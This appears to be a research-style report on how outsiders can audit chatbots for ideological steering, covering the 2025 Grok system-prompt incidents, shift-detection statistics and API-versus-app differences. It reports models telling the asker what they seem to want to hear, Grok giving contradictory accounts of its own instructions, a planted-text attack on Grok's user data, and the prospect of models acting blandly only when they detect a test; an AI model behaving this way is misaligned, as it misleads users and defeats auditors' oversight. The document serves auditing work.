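# Who Can Audit Deployed AI Models for Ideological Steering

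## What ideological steering is and what an auditor needs

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on large language models, which write answers using statistical patterns learned from very large collections of text. The company that runs a chatbot chooses the text its model learns from, decides which answers to reward and writes the standing instructions the model receives in each conversation. Any of these choices can slant what users read about abortion, immigration or a war. *Ideological steering* is a deliberate choice by whoever controls a model to move its answers toward a political or ideological position. An auditor, working inside or outside the company, tries to establish whether anyone made such a choice.

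Users can't easily detect steering themselves. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single odd reply proves little. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, also point out that small changes in framing can influence people who do not notice them. In an example close to politics, *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some companies' models play down controversies about their own makers, but found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. Detecting this pattern took fairly large-scale statistical tests, as it was not apparent in ordinary conversation.

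### Steering, lean, error and adaptation

A *political lean* is a measured tilt in a model's answers, whatever its cause. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed issues without telling them which model had written each one. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval on average from the liberal side than from the conservative side. Grok's did not, though its lean changed direction from issue to issue. The study shows a lean in four models, but not whether the companies wanted it, never considered it, or tried and failed to remove it.

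Models also produce plain falsehoods, often called hallucinations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, separated these from steering in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency is generally less concerned with inaccuracies that come from the limits of the technology. In late 2025, one of Google's models invented criminal allegations against Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency*, a brief from a conservative think tank, lists the incident under ideological bias, but a single invented allegation could equally be an ordinary error. If such errors fell mainly on one party's politicians, they would show a lean, but they would count as steering only if they resulted from someone's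 choice.

A model may also adapt its answers to the user. This becomes steering when the company uses what it knows about a user to push that user toward a position the company has chosen. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the ideology a model expresses shifts with the persona it is given, so a user who asks for a socialist's view of rent control, or who merely writes like a socialist, may get a different answer from other users. Executive Order 14319, which covers the models that US federal agencies buy, leaves room for such adaptation. It forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments but exempts judgments "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user" (Federal Register, 2025).

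### Where steering can enter

A company can steer a model as early as the training data, by including, excluding or repeating sources. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that such data are often biased by accident and sometimes on purpose. But editing a whole corpus to change one opinion would be laborious, and the effect would be hard to predict.

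Post-training, which follows the model's first pass over text, gives a company finer control over how the model answers. The company often has people compare answers and rewards the model for the kind they prefer. A company that wants a particular slant can write it into the raters' instructions or choose raters who share it. It can also train the model further on partisan examples, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) notes earlier research in which such training moved models across the political spectrum. But post-training can also produce a slant that nobody intended. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups that filed joint comments against the FTC's proposal, stress that no developer can finish post-training without making value-laden choices.

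Changing the system prompt is the easiest way to steer a model. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message, and the user normally does not see it. A change takes effect at once and needs no retraining. In one of their experiments, Kröger and Barkett added a few sentences that cast the model as a believer in a conspiracy theory and told it to let those values guide its answers without mentioning them. They caution that it is still unclear whether a prompt can hold a model to a coherent ideology. A poorly written instruction may have a much larger effect than its writer intended, or a different one.

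Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and the choice of sources shapes the reply. In July 2025 Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about these products, recorded that Grok 4 sometimes answered questions on controversial subjects by first searching X, the social network, for posts by Elon Musk, who owns xAI. xAI said that the model, having no opinion of its own, searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could match it. If that is right, retrieval tilted the answers toward the owner's views without anyone ordering it. xAI then added a line to the system prompt telling the model not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

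Output filters block or alter answers before they reach the user. Each refusal can look impartial even when the refusals as a set are not. Fisher and colleagues warn that a system that declines only one side's requests is biased as a whole. Motoki et al. (2025) report that ChatGPT more than once declined to produce text or images expressing some widely held views, citing the risk of bias or misinformation. An outsider cannot easily tell whether such a refusal comes from a filter or from the model's post-training.

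The last opening is what the system remembers or knows about the user. Willison noted that in late 2024 Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could make the answers depend on those details. Rehberger demonstrated an attack by outsiders and used harmless substitutions, such as one city for another. A company could use the same mechanism to give voters in one state answers with a different emphasis, and an auditor using a blank account elsewhere would miss it.

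### The May 2025 Grok episode

On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into public replies on X. The phrase refers to the claim that the country's white farmers are victims of a genocide, which the South African government strongly denies. Newsday (2025) reported that users who asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service's return to the HBO name received commentary on farm attacks. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had been making similar claims on X.

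Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points whatever the question. That was a good inference about the mechanism, but it did not show who was responsible or why they did it. Grok's own replies were no help because they contradicted each other. In one, reported by Space Daily, it said it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic. In another, given to CNBC and reported by eWeek, it denied any such programming. The first reply may have echoed a hidden instruction, since a system prompt is part of the text the model processes, but nobody outside xAI could check.

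xAI's explanation came nearly two days after the change. As quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. xAI promised stricter checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and it put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. One published instruction read: "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." By then X users could no longer see many of the original replies, because Grok's account had deleted them.

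The company did not release the wording of the change, the name of the employee or an account of how the edit got past review. Only the company could know whether a manager had asked for the edit and whether earlier edits of the same kind had worked without being noticed. The public noticed this one only because it was clumsy. Golbeck guessed that the response was surfacing "a lot more often than it was supposed to". An instruction confined to questions about South Africa might have passed for the model's ordinary opinion.

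xAI published Grok's prompts, but it updated the public copy by hand, so readers could not assume that it matched what was running. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed prompt text that Willison found nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

### From a lean to an intention

An auditor needs separate evidence to show that a model's answers lean ideologically, that the company caused the lean, and that the company intended it. To show a lean, the auditor needs a large enough sample of answers and a standard to compare them with. Anyone who can put questions to the model can collect the sample.

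Causation is harder to establish, because the auditor has to rule out the user's wording, the web pages the system found, and chance. Comparing answers before and after a suspected change helps if the underlying model stayed the same, but it shows only that something changed. The text of the system prompt, the record of model versions, or a rerun with and without the suspect instruction would show the cause. In the Grok case, xAI itself conceded the cause.

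To judge whether steering was intentional, an auditor needs to know who requested the change, what they wanted from it, who approved it and whether they kept it after seeing the results. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully discern a decision-maker's intent, but investigators can learn something about it if they can read internal messages and question staff. Public remarks are a poor substitute. A brief from the America First Policy Institute cites an exchange in which the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias its model toward "better policies" and Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". Altman may have been joking, and the brief doesn't link his reply to a change in any model's answers.

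xAI's defence in May was precisely that the company had not meant it. An employee who rewrites the prompt does control the model for as long as the edit stands, so the episode was steering by someone. Whether it was steering by xAI depends on what others there knew. The company had told a similar story in February 2025, when Grok carried an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump and a co-founder blamed an employee who had not asked for confirmation. Two such explanations in three months point to weak controls at the least. They do not prove an order from above.

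American policy emphasizes intention, the claim outsiders are least able to prove. The executive order refers to judgments that developers "intentionally encode", and the FTC's theory of deception concerns companies that intentionally design systems to pursue undisclosed aims.

### The missing neutral point

Even the modest claim that a model's answers lean requires a neutral point to compare them with. Fisher and colleagues argue that no such point exists, because moderate views are themselves political positions, silence tends to favour the stronger side, and the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values such as tolerance and civility. They propose approximating neutrality instead, and auditors do something similar whenever they pick a baseline.

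A common standard is equal treatment of mirrored requests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs a left-coded topic with a right-coded one and has a second model score any difference in treatment from 0 to 2 and name the favoured side. This method doesn't require a theory of the correct answer, but it does require fair pairs, which are scarce. Identical treatment also misleads the reader when the evidence is much better on one side, and a model that refuses both requests passes because it treats them the same.

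Another baseline is the centre of public opinion. Motoki et al. compared ChatGPT with the average American and found a marked mismatch in values. But a chatbot with users in many countries has more than one public, and Stray and colleagues object that nobody has argued that the spread of human opinion, or the zero point of a political quiz, is neutral. They instead measure approval of the answer itself, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are its approval from the two sides of an issue. They first discard any answer if another would get more approval from one side without getting less from the other. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

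Suppose answer A scores 80 and 40 with the two sides, B scores 65 and 63, and C scores 50 and 50. C is the most equal, but both sides prefer B, so C drops out and B wins. In the study, the winner was usually an answer that gave each side a short paragraph and closed by acknowledging the tradeoffs. Approval of this format differed by less than 5% between the sides on average, and was less than 10% lower than approval of answers that simply argued the rater's own case. So broad approval is attainable, at least among Americans and on questions of value. The study deliberately excluded purely factual disputes.

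For those, expert consensus seems a natural standard when the question is factual, such as whether the climate is warming, and the executive order itself directs models to put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first. Consensus cannot settle whether to tax carbon, because people who accept the same forecasts weigh the costs differently. Someone must also choose the experts, and the three advocacy groups warn that if one Commission may certify what counts as accurate, a later one may do the same for vaccine safety or American history.

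The remaining candidate for a baseline is the company's own disclosed position, whether or not it is neutral. The America First Policy Institute wants government to make companies reveal where they have set the ideological "dial" without telling them where to set it. The advocacy groups, which agree with the institute on little else, would accept disclosure of facts such as training sources or the system prompt, but they object to making a company profess an ideology. An auditor could then test the model against what the company disclosed. This baseline is only as good as the disclosure, as the July 2025 gap in xAI's published prompts shows.

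An auditor can detect steering after release without settling the dispute. The auditor can compare a model's answers with its earlier ones, as Kröger and Barkett do, and look for a sudden shift in any direction. This method would have caught the May 2025 change, but it would miss a slant that the company built in before the auditor's first sample.

### Standing, and four ways to get it

An auditor of chatbots needs a legal right to examine the system or sue over it, the access needed to test a given claim, and enough independence for others to believe the result. Legal standing, the right to bring a case, is not enough alone.

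Each party to the Grok affair lacked something an auditor needs. Golbeck could question the chatbot freely and had no stake in xAI, but could not require the company to disclose the prompt. xAI had every record but was investigating itself. The FTC can bring deception cases, but its chairman presented the planned policy as advancing one of President Trump's goals in the agency's announcement (FTC, 2026), and the advocacy groups read the proposal as labelling one side of a political debate disfavoured. A finding of bias from the FTC would persuade some people, but others would take it as confirming their suspicion that the agency is partisan.

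Four institutional routes are open, each with its own mixture of right, access and credibility:

- Academic auditors work through an API, a connection that lets a program send questions to a model and record its answers without seeing its inner workings.
- In Europe the Digital Services Act (DSA) provides for official investigations, paid audits and researchers' access to data, and its strictest duties will bind ChatGPT from January 2027, after the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports.
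- American regulators can pursue companies that deceive consumers, while government buyers can write conditions into their contracts.
- The companies can examine their own models with full access, or admit embedded assessors, outside organisations whose staff work from within under a contract.

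## Testing a model for steering through its API

Auditing a model through its API is cheap. For *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) collected more than 17,000 political essays from 27 models and spent about $350 on the commercial ones. Companies and campaign groups can run the same kind of test. Whoever runs it makes choices at each step that can change the result.

### From topics to a baseline

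An auditor first has to choose topics. Picking them by hand can bias the audit, so it helps to borrow a list that somebody else drew up for another purpose. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) did this in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a study of the Swedish election of September 2026 led from Chalmers University of Technology. They took 97 policy proposals from three online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties, and added ten of their own. The questionnaires also supplied each party's position on the 97. But a published list can be lopsided too. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) counted 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones in the Political Compass Test, a 62-item quiz that auditors often use, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would score right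 of centre.

The auditor next chooses the prompts. Many audits use questionnaires that require a single letter or name as an answer, which are easy to score but unlike most real use. In October 2026 Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Those figures cover only answers given under that instruction, and OpenAI objected that a test through its developer interface does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

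Bruinsma and colleagues used 77 writing tasks based on real users' requests, such as an opinion piece or a LinkedIn post. They combined every proposal with every task in a neutral, a positive and a negative form. The neutral form shows what a model does by default, and the other two show whether it will argue either side when told to, which all six models usually did. The choice of format can affect the finding. The Swedish writing tasks showed no clear party preference, while the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when users asked for voting advice. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different countries, but an audit of writing help cannot replace an audit of voting advice.

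The auditor then has to sample the model's answers, because a model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Bruinsma and colleagues set it to zero, which removes most of the randomness, and asked each prompt once, relying on the 77 tasks for variety. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 0.7 and ran each prompt ten times. Either approach is defensible if the auditor records the settings, the dates and the exact model identifiers.

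Auditors also need to check how their software records missing or unreadable answers. In the Swedish study, 1,952 requests came back blank, 1,720 of them from DeepSeek's model, and the collection program logged them as complete. Bućan and colleagues found that their own program had counted unreadable answers as neutral, which makes models look more moderate than they are. Correcting the error barely changed their main figures.

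Auditors can't score 148,000 texts by hand, so they usually have another model do it, and that model's scores need to be checked against people's. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi rated 248 essays themselves and found that their scoring model agreed with them 90.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.807 (kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect). Bruinsma and colleagues scored with Gemini 2.5 Flash and set aside 540 answers for two human coders, who had not finished when the draft came out. One of the six models in that study was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is closely related to the scorer. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, with two AI judges from different companies. A biased scorer affects claims about neutrality more than comparisons between models, because it tends to push every model's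 score the same way.

Last, the auditor compares the scores with a baseline. Bruinsma and colleagues could not show that any model was closer to one party than to another in Sweden, but they note that a similar test in the United States placed every model nearer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The most useful baseline for detecting steering is the same model's earlier answers.

### Looking for a sudden shift

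Kröger and Barkett built their method on that baseline, adapting a test that Levin and colleagues published in 2025 for checking whether a service uses someone else's system prompt. The auditor needs a few open questions on a topic, a batch of answers to each from before any suspected change, a second batch from later, and a significance threshold, which Kröger and Barkett set at 5%. Each of their experiments used five questions written by GPT-4o.

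A separate program converts every answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor averages the embeddings in each batch, which gives two vectors, *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, and computes the cosine similarity between them:

*s* = (*μ*₁ · *μ*₂) / (‖*μ*₁‖ ‖*μ*₂‖)

This equals 1 when the two averages point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so *s* will almost never be exactly 1, and the auditor needs to know how low it could fall by chance. For each question, the program therefore pools the early and late answers, shuffles them, splits them into two new batches and computes *s* again, repeating this many times. If nothing has changed, the real split into early and late should look like any other shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a similarity as low as the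 real one or lower, and the test reports a change if it is below 5%.

Kröger and Barkett tried the method on system prompts they had edited themselves. The first experiment added one of 20 religious outlooks to a plain prompt and ran 100 comparisons on each of three models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Across all three, the test missed 9 of 231 altered prompts and raised 3 false alarms on 69 unaltered ones. The second experiment used the covert conspiracy-theory prompts. Its questions were about general politics, such as economic inequality, and never about the theory itself, yet the test missed only 1 of 186 altered prompts and raised 2 false alarms on 114 unaltered ones. The third compared Grok 4's published system prompt with a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian outlook. The test was right in all 50 trials, flagging the 37 that used the rewritten prompt and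 none of the 13 in which nothing had changed. However, all 37 used the same rewrite, which inserted the outlook in five places, so the result is little evidence of how the test would perform on a subtler edit.

A larger gap is that Kröger and Barkett never tested a change with no political content, such as an instruction to write shorter answers. In every unaltered pair, the two system prompts were identical. Their experiments therefore show that the test can detect edits, but not whether it can distinguish an ideological edit from a harmless one. There is reason to doubt that it can, because they report Levin and colleagues' finding that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. A move to the left and a move to the right can also lower the statistic *s* by the same amount, so an auditor who gets an alarm still has to read or score the answers to find the direction.

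Regular monitoring also produces false alarms. An auditor who checks 20 topics every day at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm a day from an unchanged model. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. The method also assumes that the underlying model stays fixed, which companies do not promise. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) made 248,400 API calls over 13 months to audit fairness in decisions about people, and found that a model called under the same identifier a year later had a significantly different pattern of bias. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements. An auditor who found a similar shift in a model's political bias would have to consider an ordinary update before suspecting steering.

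### How many answers are enough

An auditor who wants a direction as well as an alarm can count favourable answers. Suppose a model argues for a carbon tax in half of its answers, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 55%. A standard approximation gives the number of answers needed in each condition, before and after:

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *p* is the starting share, 0.5, and *d* is the change, 0.05. The value *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The test therefore needs 2 × 0.25 × 2.8² / 0.0025, or about 1,570 answers per condition. Because *d* is squared, detecting a rise half as large would take four times as many, roughly 6,280.

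The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but in an API audit they usually aren't. Twenty answers to one prompt resemble each other more than answers to twenty different prompts. If the auditor collects *m* answers per prompt and the correlation among them is *ρ*, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the auditor needs about 4,550 answers per condition, spread over about 228 prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs more than 16,000.

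Real correlations between answers can be even higher. When Törnberg and Schimmel put the same multiple-choice questions to models four times, the models most often gave the same letter every time. Repeating such a question further adds almost no information, so the money is better spent on new prompts. Answers to different wordings of a question on one issue also tend to shift together, so an audit with thousands of answers on six issues may provide little more evidence than one independent observation per issue. Using the same prompts before and after a change to the model recovers some of the lost precision, because each prompt's own tilt cancels out of the comparison. The remaining limit on precision is how much the shift in answers varies from prompt to prompt.

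### The asker changes the answer

A large sample does not help if the wording biases every answer in the same direction. Törnberg and Schimmel tested one possible source of such bias, the apparent politics of the person asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) to the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For one Pew set, they could compare the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

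On the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time when the question had no introduction. Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view. The share fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. When the asker instead claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%. By their measure of distance between the models' answers and the public's, the rightward shift was about eight times as large as the leftward one.

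Their explanation is that a question with no introduction already suggests a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' favourite 75% of the time if the asker gave no introduction, 87% if the asker claimed to be progressive, and 19% if the asker claimed to be conservative. When they had the models describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or someone similar.

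This is suggestive, but in the same probe the models placed the unnamed asker at an average of 3.9 on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, which is almost exactly the middle. A model may also read "as a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the shift almost certainly comes from following instructions. The lean also remained when the asker claimed to be an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, with answers moving less than a tenth as far as they did for the conservative.

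These models do lean left under the usual test conditions, but how far depends heavily on who seems to be asking. An auditor who reports the lean as the company's chosen position could be mistaking a model's habit of agreeing with people for a political decision. The descriptions of the asker also raise the worry that, if models can recognise a questionnaire, a company could train its model to be bland only on questionnaires. Prompts that resemble ordinary requests are harder to single out.

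### Personas and the single score

Bućan and colleagues put the political cue in the system prompt, where a company would put it. They wrote twelve personas, covering the economic left, the economic right, social libertarianism and social authoritarianism at three strengths each, and added a baseline with no persona. Seven models (GPT-5, Claude, Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen) answered 70 questionnaire items ten times under each of the 13 conditions, giving 63,700 responses. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% of the variation in scores on social questions. The choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either.

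Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the first pair of numbers is partly built into the design, since they chose personas to span the political range. They also cite an audit of 26 models that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording. In that audit, differences between models explained more than 90% of the variation. The two results are compatible, because each share depends on what the auditor chose to vary. But the design did not guarantee that all seven models' answers would shift, since a model that firmly resisted political instructions would have kept its answers the same. Kröger and Barkett had left open whether a prompt can hold a model to a coherent ideology. For questionnaires, at least, a paragraph or so of instructions moves the answers a long way in the intended direction. The format may exaggerate this, as the models had to choose one label and could not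 give a mixed answer.

In the study, the strongest right-wing economic persona moved the models by an average of 52 points on scales that run from 0 to 100, and the strongest left-wing one moved them by 38. This difference doesn't show that the models turn right more readily, because six of the seven started on the economic left and had further to travel in that direction. They finished closer to the target under the left-wing persona (about 8 points away) than under the right-wing one (about 11). Starting positions probably also explain part of the lopsided shift that Törnberg and Schimmel found.

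Both studies are evidence against political tests that reduce a model to one score. Such a score combines the model's default tendency, its reaction to who seems to be asking and the balance of the quiz, and it doesn't show what the model will say under other instructions. In Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's audit, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 both scored close to the centre of the Political Compass. When the auditors assigned extreme personas, GPT-4's positions spread over 45% of the map and DeepSeek-V2's over less than 6%. A company could steer a model by narrowing that range, for example by having it refuse to make one side's arguments, without changing the default score much.

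Auditors can partly correct for this by reporting results for several kinds of user and several system prompts. The single score remains useful only for detecting changes. If the prompts, the apparent user and the scorer stay the same, the distortions they introduce stay roughly the same too, so a jump from one month to the next still means that something in the system changed.

### Grok and the Swedish election

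In the study by Bruinsma and colleagues, one model differed from the others and its owner has strong public views, which makes the study a good case for asking whether a measured difference amounts to steering. Between 30 July and 12 August 2026, they sent 24,717 prompts to each of six models, for a total of 148,302 requests on 107 issues. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest and Grok 4.3. The scoring model labelled each text on a five-step scale from entirely for the proposal (+2) to entirely against it (−2). A model's position on an issue is its average score on the neutrally worded tasks.

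On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for instance, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its three refusals do not count towards the score. The average is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
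|---|---|---|
| Oblige health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Make people with dual citizenship eligible for deportation | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Make children eligible for prison sentences | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

One innocent explanation is that Grok argues for whatever proposal it is given. It wrote one-sided supporting texts more often than any other model, and the first four proposals in the table are all conservative, so agreeableness would look like conservatism. The last row is evidence against this explanation, since the conservative answer there is no and Grok leaned towards no, but it is only one proposal. The issue list also includes migration proposals that point the other way, such as more labour immigration, and a systematic comparison of the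 two groups would be a better test.

Grok's lean is also relative to the other models. Grok was almost exactly as far from Sweden's centre-left Social Democrats as from the centre-right Moderates, and furthest from the Left Party. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences in party distance was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A reader who takes the other five models as neutral will conclude that Grok is off-centre on migration, but one who starts from the policies of Sweden's governing parties could as easily conclude that the other five are off-centre.

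Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, linked the result to Grok's owner, Musk, in Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Johansson said that Musk has called for a model that better matches his own politics, and that more of those values appear in Grok's texts. A stated wish and a matching pattern make steering more plausible than the pattern alone would. The paper is more careful and warns against treating such patterns as direct evidence of a model's ideology, because they may come from safety policies, system instructions, training data or post-training.

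Several explanations fit the same table. xAI may have trained Grok towards Musk's positions. Grok may have learned from a different mix of text, without anyone intending to influence its answers on Swedish migration policy. Or the other five companies may have trained their models to be wary of harsh proposals on migrants and criminals while xAI did not, in which case the deliberate choices were mostly theirs. Grok 4's tendency to search for Musk's posts, which xAI says was unplanned, shows that a model's answers can drift towards its owner's views without anyone ordering it. The study took only one sample, over two weeks, so it cannot show whether or when Grok's answers changed.

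The result shows that Grok leans to one side on some issues relative to five competitors, and steering remains a possible explanation. Further API tests could strengthen or weaken that explanation. An auditor could repeat the prompts with each new version of Grok and look for sudden changes in its answers. The auditor could also pick issues on which Musk disagrees with most conservatives and check whose position Grok's answers match. If they matched Musk's, a generally conservative mix of training text would be a poor explanation for the lean.

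### What an API audit can establish

API access gives good evidence of a lean if the auditor names the baseline and varies who is asking. It gives even better evidence of differences between models, since every model gets the same prompts and the same scorer. It can also show change over time if someone sampled the old version and kept a record of its answers. Outsiders can check all of these findings. Bućan and colleagues released their prompts, raw answers and code, so a sceptic who suspects them of picking convenient questions can rerun the analysis with different ones. A European Union programme funded their work, and they declare no commercial relationship with the seven companies, so their independence is easier to defend than that of a company testing itself.

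*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) distinguishes detecting a shift in a system's behaviour from identifying the mechanism that caused it, and argues that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot in general do the second. A new system prompt, a round of post-training and a filter that rewrites answers could all produce the same change in the outputs. Collecting more answers would let the auditor measure the change more precisely, but not determine which of these caused it. The auditor can narrow the possible causes if a shift appears overnight while the company says the model is the same, or if the pattern is too specific to be an accident, but neither kind of evidence shows which component changed.

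The answers contain even less evidence of intent, and an academic with an API account cannot make anyone produce the internal records that would show it. The most such an auditor can do is document a lean or a shift thoroughly enough to give someone with the power to demand those records a reason to do so. The evidence will be stronger if the model behind the API behaves like the chatbot that people use.

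## Testing the chatbot that users actually see

A company can respond to an API audit by pointing out that the public uses a different product. Meta made this objection in 2024, after journalists asked its Llama 2 model election questions. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Meta called Llama 2 "a model for developers" and said that Meta AI, its public chatbot, had mostly directed people to their state election authorities. OpenAI objected to Convovo's midterm test on similar grounds. Studies that compare API models with public chatbots largely support the objection, even though it suits the companies.

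### What the product adds

An auditor using an API controls most of what the model receives. In a consumer chatbot, the company adds its own system prompt and may let the model search the web. It may also choose which model answers, as OpenAI does when it sends some sensitive conversations to a slower reasoning model. Moderation can also be stricter than through the API. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini. One AI judge classified 18% of the responses from each website as moderated, compared with 13% from ChatGPT's API and 9% from Gemini's.

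Many chatbots also have a memory. ChatGPT draws on a user's earlier conversations to tailor later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Even with memory turned off, models can often still access the user's full name, general location and usage data, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton University.

The product may change during an audit. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026, between two rounds of a study of election information, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election queries in incognito mode and gave only links. Someone comparing the two rounds could have mistaken this product decision for a change in the model.

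These differences affect how much to trust even a careful API audit. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, collected 2,400 answers about voting in ten American states for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They queried five of the six models through an API and warn that the consumer versions may have election safeguards that the API versions lack. None of the models, including Grok, cited a link to X. A year earlier, however, Willison had seen Grok 4 search X for Musk's posts, so an auditor would need to repeat the test in the Grok app before concluding that X no longer shapes its answers.

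### How far the two versions differ

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's chat window with its API in long conversations about conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted its messages into the chat window by hand, while a program sent messages to the API. The study covered 56 conversations, one for each combination of opening prompt (14 in total), model (ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5) and route (chat window or API). Two research assistants graded each reply for good behaviours, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

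OpenAI had presented the API versions of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 as the ones to use for evaluating ChatGPT's behaviour. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 differed less, and behaved somewhat worse in the chat window. An auditor therefore can't correct API results by a fixed amount.

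Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5's API with those of an earlier project that used the same prompts in August. In August the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October the ratio had roughly reversed under the same model name. The study is small and its human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader's scores the researchers used.

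For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own chatbots and return the answers. They also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the API. When asked to recommend five companies, the API versions named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. Answers to knowledge questions also varied more in users' accounts, though the researchers had picked questions on which the API's answers already varied. The comparison does not separate the effects of memory, the system prompt, location and other differences between an account and the API.

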